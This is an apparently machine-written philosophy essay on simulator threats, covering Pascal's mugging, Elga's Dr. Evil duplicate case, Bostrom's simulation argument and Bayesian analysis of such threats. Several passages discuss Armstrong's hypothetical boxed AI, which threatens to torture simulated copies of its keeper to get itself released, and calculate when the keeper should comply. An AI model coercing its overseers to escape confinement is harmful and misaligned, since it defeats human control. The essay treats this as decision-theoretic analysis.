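# Simulator threats: should a rational agent update on the chance that its world is a simulation run by a capricious owner?

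## What a simulator threat is, and what the simulation argument says

A simulator threat is the prospect that whoever runs the computer that simulates an agent's world will harm the agent, or other people, unless the agent acts in a certain way. Such threats interest philosophers because they combine two ideas. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that most people with experiences like ours may, for all we know, live inside computers. The second idea is expected-value reasoning, which weighs each outcome by its probability, so a large enough harm can matter a great deal even when it is very unlikely. Together, these ideas seem to give some leverage to anyone who can describe a terrible punishment from outside the world.

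A simulation's simulator, or owner, is whoever runs it and can change or end it. Base reality is the world that does not run on another world's computer. An owner may have wishes that the people inside the simulation can work out, or may be capricious, treating the simulation in ways those people could not predict.

### Threats that someone speaks, threats to copies, threats that nobody makes

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he is refused, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, the Matrix is a computer-generated world whose inhabitants think it is real.) The number is deliberately absurd. Even 3^^^3, which is much smaller, is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky notes that for the stranger to be telling the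 truth, our world would have to be a computation inside a larger world that can run computations of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator there. The stranger is making a spoken threat, in which a person in the agent's world claims power from outside it. Pascal's mugging has since become the name for any case in which an improbable claim about enormous stakes dominates an expected-value calculation.

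The standard example of a different kind of threat, the copy threat, comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable station on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the station. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

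The Force cannot reach Dr. Evil and has not threatened him, so the message gives its reader reason to worry only if he cannot be sure that he is not Dup. Elga's duplicate lives in a laboratory, but the same threat works with software copies. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) retells a case by Stuart Armstrong in which a keeper has shut an AI in a box, where it can only compute and talk. The AI tells the keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. When he replies that he does not care about copies, the AI says that it made them five minutes ago, which leaves him unsure which of the million and one he is.

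A threat can also be inferred, without anyone stating it. Near the end of his 2003 paper, Bostrom observed that people who cannot be sure they live in base reality have to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. The agent then has to guess both that an owner exists and what the owner wants. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) allowed that the idea of rewards for following familiar moral norms gains "a little bit of credibility", because the simulators might descend from humans who recognised those norms. This is a weak basis for guessing what an owner wants, but it is about the best available.

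### Belief, act and policy

Elga begins by dividing the question of what Dr. Evil ought to do into what he ought to believe and how his beliefs and values together should guide his action. The wider debate needs a third question, about policy, and people often answer one of the three as though it settled the others.

The first question is whether the message should reduce Dr. Evil's confidence that he is Dr. Evil. Even if it should, and he now thinks there is a 50% chance that he is Dup, it doesn't follow that he should surrender. A villain who wanted the Earth destroyed more than he feared torture could accept those odds and go ahead with the launch. Elga's conclusion that he should surrender also depends on the premise that the plan is not worth the risk.

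The question of policy is what sort of agent it is best to be before any message comes. If the Force could tell in advance that Dr. Evil would never give in to such a message, it would have little reason to build Dup. So a settled policy of refusal might protect him, even if surrender looks like the better act once the message has arrived and Dup exists. Decision theorists dispute whether a rational agent can hold to the policy at that point.

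A person who says she would ignore the stranger in the street may mean that she does not believe him, that paying him would change nothing even if he had the powers he claims, or that she does not want to be known as someone who pays. An argument that refutes the first reason does not refute the other two.

### How evidence moves a belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Someone unsure who won the 1955 World Series might have a credence of 0.7 in the Yankees and 0.3 in the Dodgers. To update is to change credences in response to evidence, and the standard rule for doing so is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

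P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Here P(H) is the agent's credence in H before seeing the evidence E, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(H | E) is the credence the agent should have in H after seeing E.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to a spoken threat. Suppose the listener's initial credence that the stranger has power from outside the world is 0.001, which is generous. Suppose also that someone with such power would make this threat with probability 0.2, and that someone without it would make it, as a trick or a joke, with probability 0.01. Among a million strangers, 1,000 would have the power, and 200 of those would make the threat. Of the other 999,000, 9,990 would make it anyway. Of the 10,190 threats, 200 would be genuine, so hearing one should raise the listener's credence from 0.001 to about 0.02.

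The listener's credence rose because the likelihood ratio was 20 (0.2 divided by 0.01). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces it. Beings with power over the world may seldom bother with five dollars. If only two in a thousand of them would make such a demand, the ratio is 0.2, and hearing the threat should *lower* the listener's credence to about 0.0002. Nobody has data on how often real owners make threats, so even the direction of the update is a matter of judgement.

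Bostrom makes the same point about supposed "glitches in the Matrix". He argues that people would sometimes report glitches even in base reality, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud produce such reports. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. If a window popped up in front of you with text saying that you live in a simulation and a button to click for more information, he would count that as showing that you do. A spoken threat seems much closer to the glitch report than to the window, since any human being can easily make one.

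Copy threats involve a different kind of belief, which philosophers call self-locating. It is a belief about who, where or when one is. Elga illustrates it with O'Leary, who spends the night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he may know everything that happens during the night and still not know what time it is. Similarly, Dr. Evil is certain that both Dr. Evil and Dup exist, but he does not know which of them he is.

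Elga's indifference principle requires an agent to divide credence evenly among being each of the individuals in a single world whose situations the agent cannot tell from their own. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects this principle. The principle does not apply across different possible worlds, and Elga thinks it absurd to give equal credence to the ordinary world and to another possible world in which one is a brain in a vat having the same experiences. A spoken threat depends on the listener believing something strange about what the world contains, and the principle does not support that belief.

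### Bostrom's argument

An inferred threat requires some reason to suspect that there is an owner. The simulation argument is the best-known attempt to give such a reason. Bostrom starts by accepting modern science and asks what it implies about people like us, rather than posing a sceptical puzzle in which a demon might be deceiving us about everything.

He assumes that consciousness does not require a biological brain, so that a computer reproducing the brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would have experiences. He then considers civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, meaning that they have acquired most of the technology that known physical law permits. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, each covering the whole mental history of humankind. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

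1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let p be the share of all human-level civilisations that go on to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. (Bostrom writes p as the product of two fractions, one for reaching the posthuman stage and one for being interested.) For every original history there are then, on average, pN simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

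f = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor simulations, and each of those runs a thousand, then p = 0.01, N = 1,000 and pN = 10. The fraction f is 10/11, or about 0.91, so roughly nine people in ten live in a simulation even though 99 civilisations in 100 never run one. With the same N, f falls below one per cent only if p is below about one in 100,000. The larger N is, the closer p must be to zero for most people to live outside simulations, and the first two alternatives both describe a p close to zero.

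Bostrom says that if you knew a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences lived in simulations, and had no information about whether you were one of them, your credence that you are simulated should equal x. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA with no outward signs. If you know that x per cent of the population carries it and you have never been tested, your credence that you carry it should be x per cent. Elga's principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable, but Bostrom extends indifference to people who lead quite different lives, as long as the differences carry no information about who is simulated.

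Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out a flaw in the counting that had gone unnoticed for years. The formula fails if the civilisations that run simulations had much smaller populations beforehand than those that do not. For example, one civilisation might have a trillion people and never simulate anyone, while another has a billion people and then runs its own history ten times. With p = 0.5 and N = 10, the formula gives five people in six inside simulations. A direct count gives ten billion simulated people out of 1,011 billion, or about one per cent.

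Their first repair assumes that the two sorts of civilisation do not differ astronomically in this respect, and they show that limiting the difference to a factor of one million is enough. This is a mild assumption. If simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people before they became posthuman, the others would have to average over 100 million billion people to break the limit. At a steady population of 20 billion, that would take roughly 100 million years without either extinction or advanced technology. Their second repair counts only people at our stage of history, for instance those at a given distance in time from the first one-megahertz processor. According to *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, both repaired versions contain serious errors, and the corrected arguments are much less impressive.

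In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three alternatives, which puts the simulation hypothesis near one third. Readers often mistakenly take him to have argued that we probably live in a simulation. Thomas does defend that conclusion in *Simulation Expectation* (2024), and distinguishes his argument from Bostrom's. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 paper by Bostrom for a figure on the order of 20 per cent. By 2025 Bostrom would say only that the probability is "substantial", partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has. The difference between a fifth and a third hardly matters for a threat, since either is vastly higher than the credence most people would give to a stranger having magic powers.

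### What a simulation would cost

The argument depends on N being very large, which Bostrom supports with estimates of how much computation a human brain requires and how much computers could supply. One estimate for the brain, scaled up from the processing done by a piece of the retina, is about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷. He compares these figures with two machines that exist only as designs or rough calculations. One is the size of a sugar cube and would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. The other has the mass of a large planet and would perform 10⁴² operations a second.

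To estimate the computation in the whole mental history of humankind, Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and infers that the planet-sized computer could run an ancestor simulation with less than a millionth of its power for one second. The factors actually multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times his range, so at the upper end the simulation would take about fifteen millionths of the computer's power for that second. Bostrom says, correctly, that an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference. Even at the higher figure, one such computer could run roughly two trillion ancestor simulations in a year. With N at two trillion, f stays below one per cent only if fewer than about one civilisation in 200 trillion runs simulations on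 that scale.

A more serious worry is that the estimate covers brains and assumes the rest of the world needs almost no computation. Bostrom defends this by arguing that a simulator need only render what someone is observing. It can leave out the interior of the Earth, render distant stars crudely, and add microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant notices an inconsistency, the simulator can edit that person's memory or rewind a few seconds. Vazza argued in 2025, from astrophysical constraints, that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replied that critiques of this kind assume a complete simulation, which his argument never required. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it replaces a computing requirement we can calculate with trust in very clever shortcuts that nobody has built.

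Copy threats need far less computing. On the same estimates, ten minutes of one person's brain activity takes at most 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the sugar-cube machine would finish in under a tenth of a second. Simulating a million copies of the AI's keeper for five minutes each would take it about eight hours at the highest estimate and about half a minute at the lowest. Someone with hardware of that kind and a sufficiently exact scan of the victim could easily carry out a threat to copies, even if they had nowhere near enough computing power to simulate human history.

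### What a threat adds

The formula does not include what simulators want from the people they simulate. The number p counts civilisations that run ancestor simulations for any reason, and the motives Bostrom mentions are scientific value and recreation. He thinks we could estimate how closely the simulators resemble us only by speculating about why they make simulations. His practical conclusions are therefore modest. If we live in a simulation, he thinks ordinary empirical study of the world is still our best guide to how its makers have set it up. To a first approximation, he thinks we should do what we should do anyway, such as getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals.

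A simulator threat requires an owner who is paying attention to this agent, wants something the agent can do, and is disposed to do harm if the agent refuses. The agent must also know what the owner wants, either from the person making the threat or from a correct guess. Suppose someone has a credence of one third that she lives in a simulation and, given that she does, a credence of one in a million that the owner would punish her for refusing a particular demand. Her credence in that punishment is one in three million. The simulation argument bears only on the one third. Support for the one in a million has to come from the threat itself or from some theory of what owners are like.

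Even a probability of one in three million is not by itself a reason to comply, because the owner might be just as likely to inflict the same harm if she complied. Her decision depends on how much complying would lower the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm.

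## The case for updating on the chance that you are a copy

An agent has much less to guess when someone threatens its copy than when it has to infer a threat. Dr. Evil knows what the Philosophy Defense Force will do to Dup if Dup surrenders and what it will do if he doesn't. If Elga is right, Dr. Evil should also think he is as likely as not to be Dup.

### Why Dr. Evil should doubt his memories

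Before the letter arrived, Dr. Evil could have dismissed the whole plan. He was sure who he was, and he did not care what happened to any duplicate the Force might make, even one who believed himself to be Dr. Evil.

The obvious way for Dr. Evil to keep up this attitude after reading the letter is to appeal to memory. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, and people ought to trust their memories. Elga agrees, unless their other beliefs undermine those memories. For example, you should trust your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes. But if you were sure that you forget being tickled almost at once, you couldn't conclude anything from not remembering it.

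Dr. Evil's belief about Dup undermines his memories in a similar way. He is sure that two people now have these memories and that the memories mislead one of them about who he is. They may still be good evidence of what happened to Dr. Evil. Elga compares him to someone who has just received a transplant of another person's childhood memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be equally confident that somebody once held the bear and that she never did.

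So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should have some doubt. Elga wants exactly even odds, and he gets them with a coin.

### The coin and the coma

In Elga's basic case, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. Al knew beforehand what the researchers would do. Let *a* be the credence he should have, on waking, that he is Al.

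Suppose that the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate Al whatever the result. The toss has no bearing on who anyone is, so *a* should stay the same. Al's credence in heads should be 0.1, and finding out that he is Al should not change it. His credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is therefore 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*).

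The controversial step comes next. Suppose Al learns that one of those two combinations is true, without learning which. Elga claims that his credence in heads should still be 0.1:

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1

The only solution is *a* = 1/2.

To defend this step, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the toss, because he knew all along that someone would wake in just this state either way, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. A man who trusted his memories instead would conclude that he was Al, and so that the coin had landed heads. He would conclude this after every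 toss, although nine in ten land tails.

The argument applies to any two people in the same world who cannot tell their situations apart, so each additional duplicate gets an equal share of the credence. Elga recalls a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. The man notices that a program is giving all of them the experience of being a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. Elga thinks that if the man is confident that very many of the brains have experiences matching his, he should be confident that he is one of them.

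### When giving in pays

Armstrong's boxed AI applies this reasoning on a larger scale. If the AI really has made a million copies of its keeper, his credence that he is the original should be 1 in 1,000,001.

To see when he should give in, let *n* be the number of copies, *H* the harm that a copy avoids by giving in, and *C* what giving in costs the original. Both are measures of how much the agent himself minds the outcome. Assume for now that he cares only about himself, that giving in costs a copy nothing, and that nobody harms an original who refuses. Giving in pays when the chance of being a copy times the harm is greater than the chance of being the original times the cost:

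[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × *H* > [1 / (*n* + 1)] × *C*

This simplifies to *nH* > *C*. With one copy, *H* must exceed *C*, so Dr. Evil should surrender if he would find the torture worse than losing his plan. With a million copies, *H* only has to exceed a millionth of *C*. Suppose the keeper expects the AI to kill him once it is free, and would otherwise live another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. On these assumptions, he should release it to avoid anything worse than losing 21 minutes of his life, so a threat much milder than torture would be enough.

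### Weatherson's objection

All of this assumes the even split, which Weatherson rejects using a distinction from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. A roulette player facing a fair wheel does not know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for putting a precise probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's ignorance of who he is resembles our ignorance about the attack. Instead of assigning one half to being Dr. Evil and one half to being Dup, he would give both the same range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8.

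Weatherson therefore denies that Al's credence in heads must stay at 0.1 in the coma case. He thinks that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it the same, and he offers a parallel. Jane knows nothing about horses, but she knows that Mack chooses his bet on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die, so her credence that the die landed on two is one sixth. Then she learns that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her credence about the die must become as vague as her credence about the horse. Al likewise learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no precise credence about who he is, he can no longer have one about the coin.

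The algebra partly supports him. Elga's fraction gives heads a credence of 0.1 only if *a* = 1/2. If Al kept a credence of 0.9 that he was Al, it would give heads a credence of 0.5. The equation gives no reason to accept the even split to someone who doubts it, so the argument for that split has to come from the story about the coma.

The story's force depends on a difference between Jane and Al. Jane might have heard silence next door, so the party is evidence about the race and the die together. In the coma case, someone was bound to wake with these experiences however the coin landed. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, one person would wake in each run, about a hundred of them after heads. A credence of 0.1 in heads would match that frequency, and 0.5 would be far too high. Weatherson could answer that an onlooker should rely on the frequency, but Al wants to know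 which person he is. He also suggests that the stray thoughts Al has on waking might be evidence of who he is. But by the terms of the case the duplicate would have had the same thoughts, and it is hard to see what other evidence Al could use.

Weatherson's other objection is that an even split leads to a problem when there may be infinitely many copies. If Morgan has infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number, an even split requires her to give each number a credence of zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. Any even split over infinitely many options has this problem, whether or not the options concern identity.

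He then argues that even the possibility of infinity causes trouble. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus on a six. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him, tells them the same story and rolls again. He then either tortures both duplicates or makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Anyone who hears the story faces a one-in-six chance of torture on the next roll. Yet if the process ends at the first roll, Dr. Evil tortures everyone who heard the story. If it ends at the second, he tortures two in three of them, and if it ends at the third, four in seven. The proportion is always more than half.

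A limit on the number of rolls removes the conflict. Suppose Dr. Evil must stop after twenty rolls and free everybody if no six has come up. This happens only about once in forty times, but when it does, more than a million people go unharmed. If Odysseus weights the possibilities as Weatherson does, both of his calculations now give one in six. Finite hardware would impose the same kind of limit on a threatener.

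Even if Weatherson is right about belief, Dr. Evil may have to surrender. If he thinks the torture is a thousand times worse than surrender, he should surrender whenever his credence that he is Dup exceeds about 0.001. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 lies entirely above that. Comparing expected values gives no single answer only if the range reaches almost to zero. Weatherson does allow a range that wide, from 0 to 1. Even then, Dr. Evil would surrender if he followed a cautious rule and picked the act with the least bad worst case, because the worst case for refusing is certain torture.

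### Whether there are any copies

Dr. Evil knows that the Force is truthful, but the keeper doesn't know whether the AI is. The AI could type the same words without having made any copies.

How much this helps him depends on a dispute that Elga's principle does not settle, since the principle only divides credence within one world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists several rules for self-locating belief. Under generalised double halfing, the keeper first decides how likely it is that the copies exist, then splits that credence equally among the people who would exist if they did. Under generalised thirding, he also gives a possible world more weight the more people in it have his experiences. If *q* is his initial credence in the AI's claim, his credence that he is a copy is *qn*/(*n* + 1) under halfing and *qn*/(1 + *qn*) under thirding.

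| Copies claimed | Initial credence in the claim | Under double halfing, give in if the harm exceeds | Under thirding, give in if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the cost | the cost |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | a millionth of the cost | a millionth of the cost |
| 1 | 0.001 | about 2,000 times the cost | 1,000 times the cost |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000 times the cost | a thousandth of the cost |

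Thirding and halfing agree when the copies certainly exist. With a million copies and a credence of 0.001 in the claim, the odds they give the keeper of being a copy differ by a factor of about a million. Under thirding, a claim of many copies is more frightening than a claim of few, unless the keeper's initial credence falls as fast as the number rises. Under halfing, the AI gains almost nothing by claiming a million copies instead of ten.

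The AI would also need to know a great deal about the keeper. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) concludes that simulating someone's thoughts closely enough to predict a choice would require very detailed measurements of the person's brain and body, as well as knowledge of what was in the room. An AI that has only exchanged typed messages with its keeper has none of this information.

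It might instead invent a million keepers, each with a made-up past. Their experiences would not match the real keeper's, so Elga's principle would not apply to them. Elga assumes Dr. Evil is confident that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so he can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life. A keeper who took fabricated memories seriously would need a broader rule, like the one Bostrom uses for people whose lives differ, and would have to doubt much more than which keeper he was.

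### Whether a copy could tell

Some philosophers hold that a computer cannot be conscious. If they are right, a keeper who knows that he is conscious knows that he is not software, and the AI's threat fails. This argument doesn't help Dr. Evil, because Dup is a living duplicate in a laboratory.

According to Kovarik and colleagues, an AI agent cannot rule out being in a simulation, because it receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and in principle someone could supply the same stream from a simulation. People already routinely test simple programs in conditions that the programs cannot distinguish from real use. An AI agent could know all about the world, including that someone is simulating agents like it, and still not know whether it was one of them. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether humanity lives in a simulation, whose answer would drastically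 change our picture of the world as well as our place in it.

Neal points out that quantum theory does not allow anyone to duplicate a physical state exactly without disturbing it. Nobody yet knows whether this prevents copying a mind, because thought may rely only on coarser features of the brain. He guesses that a simulator could in principle create a conscious person quite similar to the original, though for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. An imperfect copy is enough for the threat, since he only has to be unable to tell that he is a copy.

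It is hard to say exactly how closely two situations must match for the indifference principle to apply. Weatherson imagines a thousand duplicates in rooms whose colours run gradually through the spectrum, so that nobody can distinguish any room from the next. If the principle is applied step by step from each room to the next, a woman looking at green walls should think she is as likely to be in the red room as in the green one. Weatherson accepts that a small change would fix this, such as counting two situations as alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same situations.

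In practice, whether an agent can tell that it is a copy depends largely on how far it can explore. Kovarik and colleagues describe two people who each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to a charity. Each program receives a list of numbers and returns a number, and Kovarik and colleagues are confident that no such program could detect a simulation. If the programs had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Dr. Evil could check whether he is on the moon by dropping a pen, since gravity there is a sixth of Earth's and a copy in a laboratory on Earth would see it fall faster. Elga rules this out by stipulating that the two have matching experiences, but a real Force would have to make them match. Someone simulating the station in software could set the gravity to any value.

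Dr. Evil might also claim to know that he is not Dup by appealing to Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. On that view Dr. Evil, who really is on the moon, may have evidence that Dup lacks, even though everything seems the same to both. Weatherson mentions this argument but doesn't rely on it, since Elga would reject Williamson's view of evidence. The argument is also of little practical help to Dr. Evil, because Dup would claim the same knowledge with the same confidence, and the Force would torture him.

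### What a copy's choice changes

The calculation depends on the assumption that a copy can save himself by giving in. The Force ensures this by making Dup's treatment depend on what Dup does. Suppose the AI had instead threatened to torture every copy unless the original released it. A copy who gave in would then change nothing, and an original who gave in would make himself worse off to help people he did not care about. A selfish agent who looks only at the effects of his own act should therefore refuse, however many copies there are.

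Neal reasons similarly about Newcomb's problem, in which a participant may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that he would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that he would take both. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, so someone deliberating could not know whether he was the real participant or the simulated one.

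The simulated participant will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing, whichever choice he makes. Neal says that if he doesn't care about the real participant, he should decide as if he were real, because otherwise his decision has no effect on his fate. Causal decision theory then tells him to take both boxes, while evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good a sign it would be, tells him to take one. This advice doesn't apply to Dup, because his choice determines whether the Force tortures him.

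Evidential reasoning also changes the answer to the AI's altered threat. Suppose the keeper is sure that the original will choose as he does. Giving in is then evidence that the original also gives in and the copies escape. The selfish keeper should give in when *nH* > *C*, as before.

### Whom the agent cares about

Neal himself doubts that a simulated participant could be so indifferent to the real one, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which he is. He also argues that someone who cares only about a narrowly defined "me" has no clear reason to care about his own future self, since who he is changes from minute to minute. If the simulated participant does care about the real one, even causal decision theory favours taking one box. This is equally likely to lose the real participant $1,000 or gain him $1 million, for an average gain of $499,500.

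Concern for each other's suffering makes no difference to the Force's threat, because neither Dr. Evil nor Dup can help the other by surrendering. It does matter if the AI makes the copies' fate depend on what the original does. An original who minds each copy's suffering as much as his own should then give in when *nH* > *C*, even if he is certain that he is the original.

An agent may instead care only about base reality. Kovarik and colleagues assume this of their agents, who care about events inside a simulation only for their effects outside it. If a keeper has that attitude and his copies' choices affect nothing outside the box, he should act as though he were the original and refuse, however many copies there are.

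Most people would count both the copies' pain and the harm outside. Suppose the keeper expects a freed AI to kill eight billion people and weighs everyone equally. If there are a million copies, and each can save himself by giving in, the keeper should release the AI only if torturing one copy is at least as bad as 8,000 deaths. A conscientious keeper may therefore refuse a threat that would make a selfish one give in for the sake of 21 minutes.

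### The brain race

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but says he is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. *Adam Elga on deterrence (2007)*, a short blog post, guesses that he would not give in himself, and admits that the guess is unfalsifiable.

Elga is uncomfortable with the defence his principle offers Dr. Evil. Before any letter arrives, Dr. Evil could fill his station with hundreds of brains in vats that have experiences matching his own and will be tortured if they surrender. When he reads the letter, he should think that he is probably one of those brains, and refuse. The Force could forestall this by making thousands of brains that will be tortured if they do not surrender, and Dr. Evil could make millions. If all the tortures are equally bad, he should surrender only when the Force's copies outnumber his own by more than *C*/*H*. Elga dislikes the thought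 that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race, but disliking this consequence does not show which step of the argument is wrong.

Weatherson notices an easier defence. Read literally, the principle compares complete descriptions of a person's situation, including every physical fact. If Dr. Evil hears of a new element whose half-life could take any of infinitely many values, he may give each complete description a credence of zero. These credences are equal, so he satisfies the principle while remaining certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson rules out this defence with a stronger version of the principle, which he suspects Elga should accept. Dr. Evil would then have to rely on building brains again.

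## The case for giving a spoken threat almost no weight

Dr. Evil has to take the Force's message seriously because he knows the Force never lies. The stranger who asks for five dollars in *Pascal's Mugging* has no such reputation and offers no evidence for his story. Most people would decide he was almost certainly lying and walk on. Explaining why they would be right is harder, because expected-value reasoning multiplies the tiny chance that he is telling the truth by the enormous harm he describes.

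### What a stranger's word is worth

The probability that the stranger would make this threat if he had the power is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability that someone without the power would make it. Suppose that one powerless person in 10,000 would do so, for money or as a joke. Hearing the threat can then multiply the odds that the stranger has the power by at most 10,000.

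The listener's final credence in the stranger's powers therefore depends mostly on her initial credence. If she started at one in a million, the threat can raise it to about 1%. If she started at 10⁻²⁴, the threat can raise it to 10⁻²⁰ at most. The stranger can't raise it much further by describing the physics of his home universe or his reasons for wanting five dollars, because an imaginative liar could give the same details.

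Testimony counts for very little here, even though we often accept very improbable claims on someone's word. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, gives the example of 20 coin tosses. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a prior probability of 1 in 1,048,576, yet anyone who watches the coin will believe whatever sequence comes up. A friend's report would be nearly as convincing. Suppose he reports such sequences correctly nine times in ten, and otherwise names a wrong one at random. The chance that he would name a particular sequence if it did not come up is about one in ten million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about nine million, which is enough to raise our confidence in the sequence he names from about one in a million to 90%.

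The friend's report is good evidence because his mistakes are spread over a million other sequences, so he would rarely report this one by mistake. Lies told for money aren't spread out this way, because someone who wants five dollars will pick whichever story is most likely to get it.

Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the threat was no evidence at all, since the stranger might kill or spare the people whether or not he got the money. Others replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the threat must be some evidence. One commenter doubted that this applied to someone with such an obvious motive to lie. Another thought the demand was evidence against his having such powers, since someone who had them would hardly need five dollars.

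This dispute matters because the stranger can choose how many victims to mention. In an ordinary decision it would make little difference, because likelihood ratios of 1 and 10,000 both leave the listener with a credence she would normally ignore.

### Why a tiny credence may not be enough

If the stranger threatens 10³⁰ people, even a credence of 10⁻²⁰ gives an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the population of the Earth and far outweighs the five dollars. To avoid this result, the listener needs a credence that falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that a standard way of assigning credences does not make them fall that fast.

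He had in mind the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised to make precise the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and measures its complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest equivalent program. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes L bits to specify has a prior of about 2⁻ᴸ. Twenty extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of about a million.

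The stranger's story is short in English, but a program for it would have to specify the whole outer universe and his link to it. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the prior far lower than the story's short wording suggests. The table shows how complex the story would have to be for the expected number of deaths to fall to one.

| Number of victims | Complexity needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 bits |
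| 10³⁰ | 100 bits |
| A googol (10¹⁰⁰) | 332 bits |
| A googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

A penalty for complexity can offset the first three figures. Computers store about 42 characters of plain text in 332 bits, and a description of a universe with a scheming operator could easily be longer. The penalty can't offset the last figure, because the stranger gets from a googol to a googolplex by changing one word, and a short program can calculate either number. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 is far larger. He imagines multiplying it by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the length of the Bible, and then a 1. The result is still roughly 3^^^^3.

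The problem would exist even if nobody ever made such a threat. To calculate an act's expected value, an agent has to add up the act's possible results under every hypothesis, and there are always slightly more complex hypotheses with vastly larger stakes. The terms keep growing, so the sum never settles on a value. Predictions don't have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability greater than 1. Yudkowsky was thinking partly of an AI that calculated this way and would act on whatever answer it got, where a person would dismiss the stranger.

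An absurdly large number may be a sign that the person making a threat is lying. A commenter on the 2007 post said he would be slightly less worried by a threat to kill ten people than by a threat to kill one, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. That is sensible with human criminals, but to offset ever larger threats, his doubts would have to keep growing in proportion to the number, all the way to odds of one in 3^^^^3. A reply in the same discussion gave the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not assume the chance was small just because so many people would die.

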